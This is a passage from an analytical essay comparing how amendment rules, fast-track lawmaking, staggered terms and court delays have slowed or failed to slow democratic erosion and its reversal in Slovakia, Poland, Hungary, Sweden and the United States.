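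The simulation shows that the method can go wrong, but not that it did in Ginsburg and Melton's data. The estimates for the three rules were imprecise, with standard errors between about 0.5 and 0.9, so chance could explain why they missed the true values. The estimate for the previous rate is better evidence of bias, since it is more than four standard errors above the true value. The objection about unchanged rules seems the strongest, because it is based on real constitutions and offers a simpler explanation of the same pattern.

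In a later test on 103 democracies, Tsebelis asked experts to rate how important each amendment was. He found that countries with rigid rules rarely amend, while countries with flexible rules may amend often or hardly at all, depending on what their politicians want. The legal scholar Richard Albert doubts that anyone can rank countries in this way, because unwritten customs can make a constitution much easier or harder to amend than its text suggests. Tsebelis replies that these effects work in both directions and should average out over many countries. Even if they do, the average is little help in predicting what one determined government will do.

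Neither side measured how long an amendment takes. A country could pass ten amendments in a decade even if each had to wait three years. We can therefore learn something from the dispute about whether amendment rules block change, but very little about how long they delay a government that has the votes.

### The case for time rules

Rogers and Bisarya want to stop what they call a one-time majority from changing the core of a democracy, meaning the rules and institutions that keep elections competitive. They propose delays that apply only to certain changes, or that start only when someone asks for them, because they don't want to slow all government. A government that can't deliver what it promised feeds the frustration that helps populist leaders win, and a state sometimes has to act fast.

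The main proposal is an intervening-election rule, under which the majority that starts an amendment can finish it only if voters return that majority to office. Otherwise the amendment fails without a court having to stop it. Another possibility is to delay the amendment's benefits. Haiti's constitution, for example, bars a president from gaining any advantage from an amendment passed under his own government. A similar rule, if enforced, would have removed much of Bukele's reason to hurry.

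One proposal for ordinary laws is to let a minority of legislators trigger a delay. In Sweden, ten members of parliament can force a 12-month pause on a bill that restricts certain fundamental rights. Poland's Senate can't veto a bill, but it has 30 days to consider one. After the opposition won the Senate in 2019, it used those days to obtain opinions from the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, and to rally the public.

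If amendment is too hard, a leader who can't change one part of a constitution may replace all of it or break the law. Tsebelis, in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, similarly describes amendment and replacement as successive steps that politicians take only when an easier one isn't enough.

The warning is reasonable, but these cases give it only mixed support. Correa replaced a constitution that was hard to amend, but he had no deputies, so he couldn't have passed an amendment through Congress even without the year's wait. Hungary's constitution was among the easiest in Europe to amend, and Fidesz replaced it anyway. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan failed to get a new constitution, then moved the country towards a presidential system through several packages of amendments. A leader's strength at the time seems to explain the choice between amending and replacing at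 least as well as the difficulty of the amendment procedure does.

To address rigidity, Rogers and Bisarya propose two routes for changing the constitution's core. A majority that includes a set share of the opposition could change it at once, while a majority without that share would have to win an election first. They model the faster route on Thailand, which requires the consent of 20 percent of the opposition. This is better than requiring only a supermajority, because a single party can't meet the condition alone, however many seats it wins.

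The rule's effect would depend heavily on who counts as the opposition. Six of El Salvador's 60 deputies came from parties other than Nuevas Ideas, and three of those six voted with the government in January 2025. If the rule counted all six as opposition, Nuevas Ideas would have had the consent of half the opposition and could have skipped the election. If it counted only the three who voted no, winning over one of them would have been enough.

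## Legislative sessions and fast-track lawmaking

Law and Justice reshaped Poland's institutions using only ordinary laws. Ordinary bills also have minimum waiting periods, but these last days or weeks, and the majority can usually vote to skip them.

### How long an ordinary bill must take

Slovakia has a single-chamber parliament, the National Council, where a bill goes through three readings. At first reading, deputies debate the bill's general merits. Committees then examine it, and deputies vote on amendments at second reading. The third reading is mostly for correcting minor errors before the final vote. The National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) sets the minimum waits.

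| Stage | Minimum wait | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Before first reading | 15 days after parliament posts the bill online | A fast-track vote |
| In committee | 30 days | A fast-track vote |
| Before second reading | 48 hours after the committees report | A fast-track vote, or an ordinary vote if the bill is simple |
| Before voting on amendments from the floor | 48 hours | A fast-track vote or an ordinary one |
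| Before third reading of an amended bill | One day | A fast-track vote or an ordinary one |

The waits in Slovakia's parliament add up to 50 days, or 47 if nobody amends the bill. Session dates can add more, because a bill posted too late for one session has to wait for the next. The constitutional lawyer Marek Domin, in *Abolition of the Special Prosecutor's Office in Slovakia*, puts the usual time in parliament at about two months. The government must also circulate its own bills for comment before they reach parliament. Radio Slovakia International's *Express approval of laws by the government* reports that making a law takes about six months, so preparing a bill probably takes longer than getting it through parliament.

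The steps after the final vote have deadlines but no minimum waits. If the president doesn't send the law back, the Speaker has at most 21 days to submit it for publication, and can do so at once. If the president does send it back, parliament debates only the president's comments, and the Speaker decides how much time the committees get.

The fast-track procedure removes all five waiting periods in the table. The government requests it and parliament approves it by a simple majority of the members present, after which a bill can become law within days or hours. The rules allow this only in extraordinary circumstances, chiefly a threat to fundamental rights or national security, or the threat of serious economic damage. But the majority decides whether these conditions are met, and Domin thinks they are broad enough to cover almost any measure.

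Even under the fast track, a rejected bill can't return for six months. This rule mainly restricts the opposition, since a majority seldom loses votes on its own bills.

### Slovakia after October 2023

Robert Fico became Slovakia's prime minister for the fourth time in October 2023. According to the Slovak National Centre for Human Rights, parliament fast-tracked two of the 105 acts it passed in 2023 up to the election on 30 September, and all ten of the acts it passed in the rest of the year. Verfassungsblog's *Hundred Days of Fico IV Administration* (2024) counts 16 fast-tracked bills out of the 22 proposed in the government's first hundred days, or 73 percent.

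The ten-out-of-ten figure exaggerates the change. A government that took office in late October could hardly have prepared an ordinary bill, consulted on it and completed the 50-day wait before New Year, so nearly anything it passed by then had to be fast-tracked. The hundred-day figure is better because it counts bills proposed, but no matching figure exists for earlier governments. Fico's opponents had also used the procedure heavily. Radio Slovakia International reported that an earlier coalition fast-tracked 23 laws in half a year and was approaching the total for a full term under Fico.

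The rush later eased, and the government seems to have hurried most over its first laws. Verfassungsblog's *Fast-track Democratic Backsliding in Slovakia* (2024) put the fast-tracked share at nearly 60 percent after ten months and described this as worse than during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2025, according to the European Commission, parliament fast-tracked 22 of 108 acts, about 20 percent. It passed another 15 proposed by individual deputies, a route that also avoids the compulsory consultation. Together, the two groups made up 34 percent of acts, down from 44 percent in 2024.

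One of these abolished the Special Prosecutor's Office, which handled corruption and other serious crime and had prosecuted several politicians, including Fico's defence minister, Robert Kaliňák. The government submitted the bill on 6 December 2023 as part of a package that also cut penalties for property crime and corruption. It justified the fast track by citing threats to fundamental rights, and the Constitutional Court had found several times that the office violated the rights of people it accused. But experts had not been calling for the office's rapid abolition.

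Opposition deputies made deliberately long speeches on the fast-track motion alone, from 8 to 25 January 2024. The coalition then won the vote and, iNFOnews reported, voted to limit debate at first reading. Parliament passed the package on 8 February, 64 days after the government submitted it.

Under the rules, an ordinary bill submitted on the same day could have completed its 50 days of waiting by 25 January, when parliament was only just approving the fast track. The fast track therefore saved little or no time in parliament, although the opposition would presumably have prolonged debate on an ordinary bill too. It mainly helped the government by letting the package skip the usual review by experts and other ministries.

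The delay helped the opposition somewhat. Almost 60,000 people joined protests lasting several weeks, and the European Commission warned that Slovakia could lose EU money. The government had planned to raise the threshold for "larger damage", which affects how seriously the law treats a property crime, from 2,660 euros to 35,000. After the criticism, it settled for 20,000.

Hasty drafting also led to later corrections. The European Commission (2024) reports that the Constitutional Court suspended parts of the reform in February, and that parliament amended it by fast track in July. By September parliament had made three significant corrections to the new penal code, one of them at an extraordinary session called because EU funds were at risk. When the court upheld most of the changes in July, the Special Prosecutor's Office had already been closed since 20 March.

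### How the majority shortened the debate

Slovakia's Constitutional Court strikes down a law for misuse of the fast track only if the majority also denied the opposition even a minimal chance to comment. Domin concludes that the abolition didn't meet this condition, partly because the opposition had spoken for almost three weeks. The speeches that delayed the law also made it harder to challenge in court. However, a judge argued in a separate opinion in another case, published by the Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic, that flaws in how parliament had passed a law were enough to make it unconstitutional. The deputies who brought that case had complained that the majority cut the second-reading debate to 12 hours.

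The coalition has since made a repeat of January 2024 impossible. The National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Zákon z 29. januára 2026* (2026), an ordinary law in force since 15 May 2026, caps debate at 37.5 hours on most items and 12.5 hours on a fast-track motion. Parties share the time in proportion to their seats, so an opposition with 45 percent of the deputies would have about five and a half hours on a fast-track motion. Deputies who run out of time can submit their speeches in writing. Even before the cap, Newsday reports, the coalition used the fast track to change whistleblower protection after limiting debate to a few hours.

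### Deputies' bills in Hungary and Poland

Rogers and Bisarya list private members' bills, which individual deputies introduce instead of the government, among the ways incumbents skip procedural steps. A 2010 Hungarian law requires ministries to publish their drafts for comment but doesn't cover deputies' bills. A ministry can therefore avoid consultation, with no extra work, by giving its bill to a friendly deputy. Fidesz used this route even for the new constitution.

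Hungarian judges sometimes enforced the rules of procedure, but this delayed the government only briefly. In December 2011 the Constitutional Court annulled a law on the legal status of churches because parliament had rewritten it just before the final vote. Parliament passed a very similar law before the end of the month.

In Poland, the Sejm, the lower house, normally has to wait seven days before a bill's first reading and another seven between the committee's report and the second reading, but it can vote to shorten both intervals. On 15 December 2015, Law and Justice deputies introduced a bill requiring the Constitutional Tribunal to hear cases in the order they arrived. The Sejm passed it on 22 December, and the Senate approved it before dawn on the 24th. President Duda signed it on the 28th, and it took effect the same day, 13 days after its introduction. Most of the time saved came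 from skipping consultation and the waits between stages, since sitting through the night saves only hours.

Polish lawmaking in general also became much faster. Poland Insight's *Poland Cuts Legislative Output to 19-Year Low, Quality Debate Continues* reports figures from the accounting firm Grant Thornton on the average time from a bill's submission to the president's signature. The average was 201 days in 2000 and 170 in 2010, and it has stayed between 68 and 106 since 2016. Grant Thornton's *Barometr prawa* (2023) says the 2022 average of 75 days was half that of a decade earlier, which implies about 150 days in 2012. Some of the fall may therefore have come before Law and Justice took power in late 2015.

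Lawmaking also stayed fast after the party left power. In 2025, under a government that had promised to repair Poland's institutions, laws took 98 days on average, still far less than in 2010. Fast lawmaking alone is therefore a poor sign of erosion. Emergencies can speed up lawmaking further. Grant Thornton's *Barometr prawa* (2021) found that Poland's Covid laws took 25 days on average, including about two days with the president.

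Cutting the average time to pass a law from 170 days to 75 saves about three months. But a government can pass dozens of laws at the same time, so the saving speeds up its overall agenda only where one law has to follow another. Three months is also short compared with the years a party would have to wait for a majority on the Constitutional Tribunal.

### Delays outside the majority's control

A required interval is binding only if the majority can't suspend it by its own vote. Poland's constitution gives the Senate 30 days to consider a bill and the president 21 days to sign it. The cabinet can cut these periods to 14 and seven days by declaring its own bill urgent, but not if the bill concerns elections, the structure of public authorities or a legal code. The Sejm can't change these periods without amending the constitution.

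The Senate and the president hardly delayed Poland's Law and Justice party in 2015, because the party controlled the Senate and President Andrzej Duda was its ally. But Duda delayed two of its court bills by vetoing them in July 2017, and revised versions became law only that December.

Poland's opposition narrowly won the Senate in October 2019. That December the Sejm passed a law making it easier to discipline judges who questioned the government's court appointments. The Senate's speaker asked the Venice Commission for an opinion, and the Senate rejected the law on 17 January 2020, four weeks after the Sejm's vote. The Sejm overrode the Senate six days later. The opposition gained about five weeks and a critical opinion from the Commission's European experts, but the law passed unchanged.

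A month's delay mattered more when an election was close. On 6 April 2020 the Sejm passed a bill to hold the 10 May presidential election entirely by post. The Senate kept the bill until 5 May and then rejected it. When the Sejm overrode the Senate, three days remained before the vote. Poland held the election on 28 June instead. The main opposition party used the extra weeks to replace its candidate, and the new candidate narrowly lost the run-off. The Senate wasn't solely responsible for the postponement, since a faction within the governing coalition had also opposed voting in May.

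Grant Thornton's averages suggest that the Senate's effect on most laws was modest. The average time from submission to signature was 69 days in 2019, 77 in 2020, 85 in 2021 and 75 in 2022. After the opposition took over the Senate, laws therefore took six to 16 days longer than before, well short of the full 30 days. The quick Covid laws pulled down the average, at least in 2020, so the Senate may have delayed other bills by more than these figures suggest.

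In Sweden, ten of the 349 members of parliament can trigger a 12-month suspension of a bill that restricts certain rights, a much longer delay than the Polish Senate can impose. The year runs from the committee's first report. Parliament can pass the bill without waiting only if five-sixths of those voting agree. A governing majority can't quickly abolish the suspension because it is part of the constitution, which parliament can amend only by voting twice, with an election in between.

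In 2011 a minority in Sweden's parliament used the suspension to delay a bill that the majority wanted to pass. The bill required telecoms companies to store data about their customers' communications, as an EU directive demanded. Parliament passed it a year later, and the EU's Court of Justice fined Sweden three million euros for being late. Nobody has tested the suspension against a government that is eroding democracy. Such a government might exploit the fact that parliament's own constitutional committee, where the governing parties may hold most of the seats, decides which bills qualify. A year is also only a quarter of a Swedish parliamentary term, so a government that starts early can still pass the law before the next election.

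In Slovakia, an incumbent with a simple majority and a friendly president can pass an ordinary law with almost no required waiting time. In Poland, the wait is up to 30 days if the opposition holds the Senate. In Sweden, it can be a year for a law that restricts rights.

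## Executive action in the United States since January 2025

President Donald Trump has mostly acted without legislation, whereas governments in Slovakia and Poland hurried bills through parliament. V-Dem's democracy score for the United States fell faster in 2025 than scores did in the best-known cases of erosion elsewhere, even though fixed calendars should slow a US president more than almost any other elected leader. Federal judges serve for life, no president can move an election date, and a constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and then ratification by 38 states. Either those calendars delay an incumbent less than they seem to, or the score fell in areas that no calendar protects.

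### What V-Dem measured

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, report that the US score on the liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. It fell by 0.04 in 2024 and 0.18 in 2025. The 2025 drop, of 24 percent, took the country from 20th place to 51st and was its largest in a single year in data going back to 1789. Over the four years of Trump's first term, the score fell by 0.12.

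| Part of the index | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The experts' ratings of Congress fell the most. On a scale from 0 to 4, their rating of congressional oversight dropped from 3.2 to 1.4, and their rating of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice dropped from 3.7 to 2.3. The Republican majority stopped using these powers, although no law took them away. It could do this from its first day, and a different majority can start using them again just as quickly.

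Judicial constraints fell only about a quarter as much. That is roughly what one would expect if life tenure protects judges, although the rating also covers whether the government obeys their rulings.

### Lindberg's comparison and the objections to it

According to El País' *EE UU pierde el estatus de democracia liberal*, Staffan Lindberg said that Trump had done in one year what took Orbán about four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight in Serbia, and Erdoğan in Turkey and Narendra Modi in India about ten. The comparison measures how long each country took to lose as many points as the United States has.

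The comparison with Hungary depends on the starting dates. The US line starts from the 2023 score, so it includes the 0.04 lost in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Scholars date the start of Hungary's decline anywhere from 2006 to 2011. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the start and end points of such episodes arbitrary in many respects. They also object to "inflated language" and too little attention to uncertainty. But they stand by the data, and their main complaint is about the worldwide trend rather than the United States.

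The comparison also covers only five countries besides the United States. It leaves out Benin, where Nord and colleagues themselves say democracy started to decline in 2018 and had broken down by 2019 under an elected president. Their claim that the US pace has no precedent in modern history is therefore stronger than the comparison supports. However, V-Dem's experts could not re-rate US elections in 2025, so the score may understate the fall.

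A larger problem is that equal losses of points need not mean equal changes in institutions. By the end of Orbán's fourth year, Hungary had a new constitution, a larger constitutional court and new judges in many senior posts. The United States had nothing similar after Trump's first year back. In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in August 2025, McKenzie Carrier and Thomas Carothers compared the United States with seven other countries. They found that it was moving faster, but that the changes were less severe and less institutionalised. Nord and colleagues cite the study to support their claim about speed.

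The Carnegie finding suggests a distinction between officials' conduct and the rules and appointments that outlast a government. Conduct is how officials use powers they already hold, such as which orders a president signs, whom he dismisses, or whether Congress asks questions. It can change on the first day of a term, and a successor can change it back. Lasting rules are statutes, constitutional provisions and court precedents, and lasting appointments are seats whose holders stay on when the government leaves. Most of the calendars that delay an incumbent protect these rules and appointments, and a democracy index can fall a long way before an incumbent changes either.

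### Orders, dismissals and money

Lindberg contrasts the 225 executive orders Trump signed in 2025 with the 49 laws Congress passed. The number of orders is about right. ABA Journal's *Report from Governmental Affairs* counts 221 in the first year of the term, compared with 162 in all four years of Biden's presidency.

The count of laws is too low. ABA Journal reports that Trump signed 68 bills in 2025. *Scalise's End of Year Recap* (2025), a statement from the office of the Republican leader in the House, already listed 61 by 23 December. The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 laws for the session, but Trump signed several of them in January 2026. With 68 laws, he signed 3.3 executive orders for every law, not 4.6.

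Congress played a small part in what Trump did, at least early on. Time counted 135 executive orders in his first hundred days, when he signed only five laws. Those orders made up about 60 percent of the year's total. Work his allies had done before he took office helped him issue them. Of the 61 laws on Scalise's list, 22 only cancelled regulations from the Biden years. Nord and colleagues describe almost all of the year's laws as minor, though the year's laws also included the very large tax and spending act of July 2025.

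A president can issue an executive order in a day, and a later president can revoke it just as quickly. Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order strengthening the rules against discrimination by federal contractors lasted almost sixty years, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. An order can therefore outlast many statutes, but only while every president wants to keep it. Scalise's office said that House Republicans had passed legislation to codify 70 of Trump's orders. Any of those bills that also passed the Senate and became law would be much harder for the next president to undo.

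Dismissals were just as quick. Trump fired the inspectors general who investigated waste and abuse in at least 17 agencies. The Department of Government Efficiency, a temporary cost-cutting body, began mass layoffs and encouraged voluntary departures. Estimates suggest that more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025. About 70 percent of the attorneys in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division left after its priorities changed.

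The administration also withheld, cancelled or redirected funds on its own authority, although the Constitution gives Congress control over spending and a 1974 law limits a president's power to hold back money that Congress has approved. In early 2025, the administration ended over 90 percent of the contracts of USAID, the foreign aid agency.

A fixed date helped Trump in a dispute over foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 allows a president to withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In late August 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel almost five billion dollars of aid that would expire on 30 September, before the 45 days had passed. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it in the meantime. The money then expired, so he did not need Congress to approve the request.

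### How long the courts took

By early 2026, opponents had filed more than 600 lawsuits against the administration, and almost 200 had reached federal courts of appeal. When an incumbent acts first and defends the action later, even a long lawsuit causes no delay unless a judge suspends the action while the case continues. Two disputes over dismissals illustrate this.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and the statute let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." If the terms are evenly spread, a president who starts with no allies on the commission needs 4.2 years to appoint a majority. Trump dismissed two members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). He cited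 none of the statutory grounds.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes what followed. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that order, because the Supreme Court had upheld this protection for this commission in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The Supreme Court suspended the order and took up the case, and on 29 June 2026 it overruled its 1935 decision, six to three. The dispute lasted about 15 months, and Slaughter was out of office for most of it.

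In August 2025, Trump declared Lisa Cook removed as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in a letter that said she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a district court issued an injunction that kept her in office while her case continued, and the appeals court declined to suspend it. On the day it decided Slaughter's case, the Supreme Court upheld the limits on removing Federal Reserve governors, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition." The bank's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president with no allies there must still wait eight years to appoint a majority.

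Slaughter and Cook both had terms that ran past their dismissals, and lower courts ruled for both. Before June 2026, the Supreme Court had suspended the order protecting Slaughter but left the one protecting Cook in force. An interim order had likewise protected some Polish judges in 2018.

Courts ruled against several other measures. Four federal judges found that Trump's orders against law firms that had represented his opponents violated free speech and other constitutional protections. The Justice Department appealed. Judges also blocked many provisions of his March 2025 order on elections, which required proof of citizenship for voter registration and restricted voting by mail. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the worldwide tariffs he had announced ten months earlier, and he responded with a new 10 percent tariff under a different law.

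Whether the administration obeys court rulings is disputed. In February 2025 a federal judge found that it was still withholding grants he had ordered it to release. Nord and colleagues state that it has refused to follow court orders, and V-Dem's experts lowered their ratings of its compliance. Trump has claimed that "He who saves his country does not violate any law." But in the Cook and tariff cases, he appealed or turned to another statute, and Cook stayed in office. In the biggest cases, he has so far mostly worked around unfavourable rulings, which harms an incumbent less than openly defying them.

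### The administration's own account

The administration says it is restoring the president's control over the executive branch. Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive power" in "a President." The administration argues that all of that power therefore belongs to one elected person, so officials who issue binding rules and bring lawsuits must answer to him, and that they do so only if he can remove them.

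Six justices accepted this argument as applied to the FTC. They relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789, nineteenth-century practice and a series of decisions since 2010 that had narrowed the 1935 precedent. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, defends the ruling on the ground that it gives the same power to any president, including a future Democrat. Nord and colleagues had called the theory behind the ruling a "fringe constitutional doctrine" in March 2026, three months before the Supreme Court adopted much of it.

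In the administration's view, an election should give the winner immediate control of the whole executive branch, and a 2024 voter has a fair complaint if a commissioner from the previous government can block the winner's policies for years. This is a serious argument, and it directly contradicts the reasoning behind staggered terms.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the constitution contains no clause on removal and that independent agencies date back to 1887. She also asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the new rule. Texas Standard quotes Slaughter's practical argument that independence lets commissions decide cases on the merits. The dissenters and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, both suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if presidents could have controlled them.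 Congress could take the powers back, but Gorsuch expects any president to veto the attempt, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Even if the theory is right, it covers only the executive branch, so it doesn't justify orders against private law firms, new rules for elections that the states run, or a refusal to spend what Congress has approved. The courts have made a similar distinction, mostly allowing Trump to dismiss officials who work under him and often stopping him when he tried to extend his power beyond the executive branch. The Federal Reserve and foreign aid money are the main exceptions.

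Dismissals that a court rules lawful may still weaken a check on the president. The legal scholar Aziz Huq told Gultasli, in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, that erosion in the United States is proceeding "under the cover of law." He argues that prosecutors who can be fired at any time have come under immense pressure to charge people Trump sees as opponents, such as the former FBI director James Comey.

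### What still has to wait

Trump dismissed the FTC commissioners first, and 15 months later the Court changed the law, which made his conduct a lasting rule. The seven-year terms remain in the statute, but a president no longer has to wait for them to expire. The Congressional Research Service expects that members of dozens of similar commissions can now probably be dismissed at will too. Carrier and Carothers described the US changes as less institutionalised ten months before this ruling, and their description now fits the agencies less well than it did.

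The ruling came quickly partly because much of the wait for a favorable Court took place before January 2025. Huq points out that Trump began his second term with six justices aligned with his party, three of whom he had appointed. The Senate had held one of the three seats open in 2016, and the other two fell vacant during his first term. A president who faced a majority that supported the 1935 precedent would have had to wait for vacancies or find another bypass. Counting from Trump's return to office therefore understates how long the takeover of the agencies took.

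Trump can dismiss a commissioner with a letter, but appointing a permanent successor takes time because it requires the Senate's consent. Leaving a seat empty is enough to stop a commission from acting, but he needs a working majority on it to write new rules. Some agencies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, can't act without a minimum number of members, so the Senate, which Democrats will control from January 2027, can stop these agencies from acting by confirming nobody.

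The president has even less control over the judiciary and elections. The Justice Department filed misconduct complaints against judges who had ruled against the administration, but removing a federal judge takes 67 votes in the Senate. Huq thinks a federal takeover of elections would be extremely hard to carry out because state and local officials run them. He thinks this is why Trump pressed Congress to pass the SAVE Act, which would put parts of election administration under federal control. The Justice Department also sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records. The midterms still took place on the fixed date, and Trump's party lost both chambers.

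The effects of executive action may last long after a later president reverses it. Trump's successor could revoke all 225 orders in a day, but replacing 300,000 employees or rebuilding aid programmes whose staff have found other work would take far longer. Carothers (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, sees "mounting and likely lasting effects" on the country's power. Most of this rebuilding would not have to wait for a fixed date, but it could still take years.

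## Governments that tried to restore democratic institutions quickly

A government that has promised voters to undo democratic erosion can state its aims openly and has good reason to hurry. It gains little from moving slowly on purpose, so most of its delays should come from fixed dates, opponents who still hold office, and the work of repair. Poland has had such a government since December 2023, and Hungary since its April 2026 election. Both governments inherited officials with long terms, but only Hungary's had the votes to amend the constitution.

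### Filling long terms before leaving

Staggered terms delay a new government's control of a court, and later they protect its appointees from being replaced by the next government. A party that governs Poland for nine years legally fills all 15 seats on the Constitutional Tribunal. If the terms are evenly spread, its successor then waits 4.8 years to appoint a majority. If a party skips this wait when it takes office but its successor does not, the party has a friendly court for its whole time in government and almost five years afterward.

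An incumbent government can also delay its successor's chance to fill a post by replacing an official before his term ends. If an official with two years left in a nine-year term resigns shortly before an election and the incumbent appoints someone else, the next government waits nine years to fill the post instead of two. Hungary's chief prosecutor, Péter Polt, left his post in 2025, more than three years before his term would have ended, to become president of the Constitutional Court. Fidesz then chose a new chief prosecutor for a nine-year term, less than a year before the next election.

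Long terms constrain a new government even more when appointments require a large majority. Hungary's parliament elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority, and it needs the same majority to change "cardinal laws", which cover subjects such as the courts and elections. A new government without that majority could wait for a judge's term to end and still be unable to fill the seat. András Baka, a former president of Hungary's supreme court whose term Orbán's government cut short, says Fidesz designed the system to survive an election defeat, according to Libertatea's *Președintele Ungariei și-a semnat propria „demisie” prin modificarea Constituției*.

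### Poland's coalition and two hostile presidents

Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December 2023 with a majority in the Sejm, but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. It moved fastest where ministers could use powers they already held. Within a week the culture minister dismissed the heads of public television and radio, and in January 2024 the justice minister replaced the national prosecutor. The ministers could make these decisions without waiting for a fixed date, though both led to legal disputes.

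New laws needed the signature of President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice whose term ran until August 2025. The coalition therefore had to wait 20 months for a chance at a friendlier president. Its candidate narrowly lost the election to Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed. Nawrocki's term runs until August 2030, almost three years past the next parliamentary election, when the government's own term ends. Angelika Nussberger, a member of the Venice Commission, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Hungary and the Venice Commission* (2026) that the president's veto blocks many of the coalition's reforms.

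The coalition also hasn't settled the status of judges who gained their posts or promotions between 2018 and 2025, after Law and Justice had changed how Poland selects judges. In 2026, the Venice Commission issued an urgent opinion on a Polish reform of their status, according to Drinóczi's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players*. Ordinary judges serve until retirement, so these posts could take decades to fall vacant, and a law to deal with them sooner needs Nawrocki's consent.

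The coalition had to wait less time for seats on the Constitutional Tribunal. By November 2026, only seven judges elected by earlier parliaments remained, according to Infor.pl's *Sędziowie, dublerzy i wakaty. Kto jest kim w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym?* Eight of the 15 seats had opened in just under three years, rather than the 4.8 years it would have taken if terms were evenly spaced. The terms were bunched because Law and Justice had filled five seats at once in December 2015. Two of those judges died in office, and the other three finished their terms together in December 2024.

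The coalition did not fill those three seats when they opened. Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov’t bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026) reports that it refused to recognise the Tribunal as legitimate. The Sejm elected judges for six empty seats only in March 2026, when three of them had been empty for 15 months. Duda might have refused to swear in new judges, but no fixed date prevented the Sejm from electing them, so the coalition chose this delay.

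Like Duda in 2015, Nawrocki then refused to seat judges whom parliament had chosen. He accepted the oaths of two of the six and said he doubted that the Sejm had elected the other four properly. The Tribunal had nine judges and needed 11 for a full bench, according to Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026). By admitting two, Nawrocki let it decide major cases while judges from the Law and Justice years kept a nine-to-two majority.

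On 9 April all six judges took an oath in parliament, addressed to President Nawrocki in his absence and certified by a notary. The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, gave offices and cases only to the two whom Nawrocki had sworn in. Polityka's *Wojna pozycyjna o Trybunał* reports that he wanted written confirmation from Nawrocki for the other four, though he admitted that custom rather than law required it. The four planned to sue. But Nawrocki's office said he would ask the Tribunal to rule on who may receive the oath, and other courts should suspend related cases until it does. The judges would then have had to wait indefinitely for a ruling from a court their opponents controlled.

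The Venice Commission sided with the judges on 13 October 2026, saying that the president's part in the oath is ceremonial and that he should receive it promptly, without reviewing the election. If he refuses or delays, judges should be able to take the oath without him, as long as they keep to the set form, someone verifies the oath, and he receives a record of it, according to TVN24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie ślubowania sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*. Maciej Berek, whom the Sejm had elected in September, took his oath in parliament the next day. Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent kwestionuje ślubowanie Berka. Spór o Trybunał Konstytucyjny trwa* (2026) reports that President Nawrocki rejected that oath too.

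On 30 October Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the four judges whom Nawrocki had turned away, claimed that her seniority entitled her to run the Tribunal and removed Święczkowski from his duties. Nawrocki accused Tusk of a forced takeover, according to The Straits Times' *Poland's president accuses Tusk of forced takeover of country's top court* (2026). Tusk replied that lawfully elected judges wanted to work and that the government had a duty to protect them. By 3 November police were keeping Święczkowski out of the building, and the head of the Supreme Court had reportedly offered him and six allied judges rooms at that court, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Co wydarzy się na Zgromadzeniu Ogólnym Sędziów TK*.

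OKO.press' *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* reports that a disciplinary panel of the Tribunal suspended Święczkowski for 12 months on 26 November and upheld his removal. The panel named in RMF24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny TK miał zdecydować ws. Święczkowskiego. Wniosek adwokata wymusił przerwę* included two judges whose oaths Nawrocki doesn't recognise. Święczkowski denies that he is suspended. The coalition's judges had gained working control of the building, but there was still no court that both sides accepted.

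The change of control came soon after the eighth seat opened, as one would expect if judges' terms determined the timing. But it also came 17 days after the Venice Commission's opinion, which may have mattered more than the vacancy. Several steps still have to wait for particular dates. The dates for judges are calculated by adding nine years to the day they started.

| Date | What falls due in Poland |
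|---|---|
| January 2027 | One more seat on the Tribunal |
| Autumn 2027 | The parliamentary election |
| November 2027 | The end of Święczkowski's suspension |
| May 2028 to April 2029 | Five more seats on the Tribunal |
| August 2030 | The end of Nawrocki's current term |
| February 2031 | Święczkowski's own seat |

Fixed terms have also ended one of the oldest disputes without resolving it. The terms of the three judges whom Duda refused to seat in 2015 would have ended in 2024, so no government can seat them now. The last judge whom Law and Justice put in one of those seats leaves in January 2027, and his successor's seat will be undisputed.

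### Hungary's two-thirds majority

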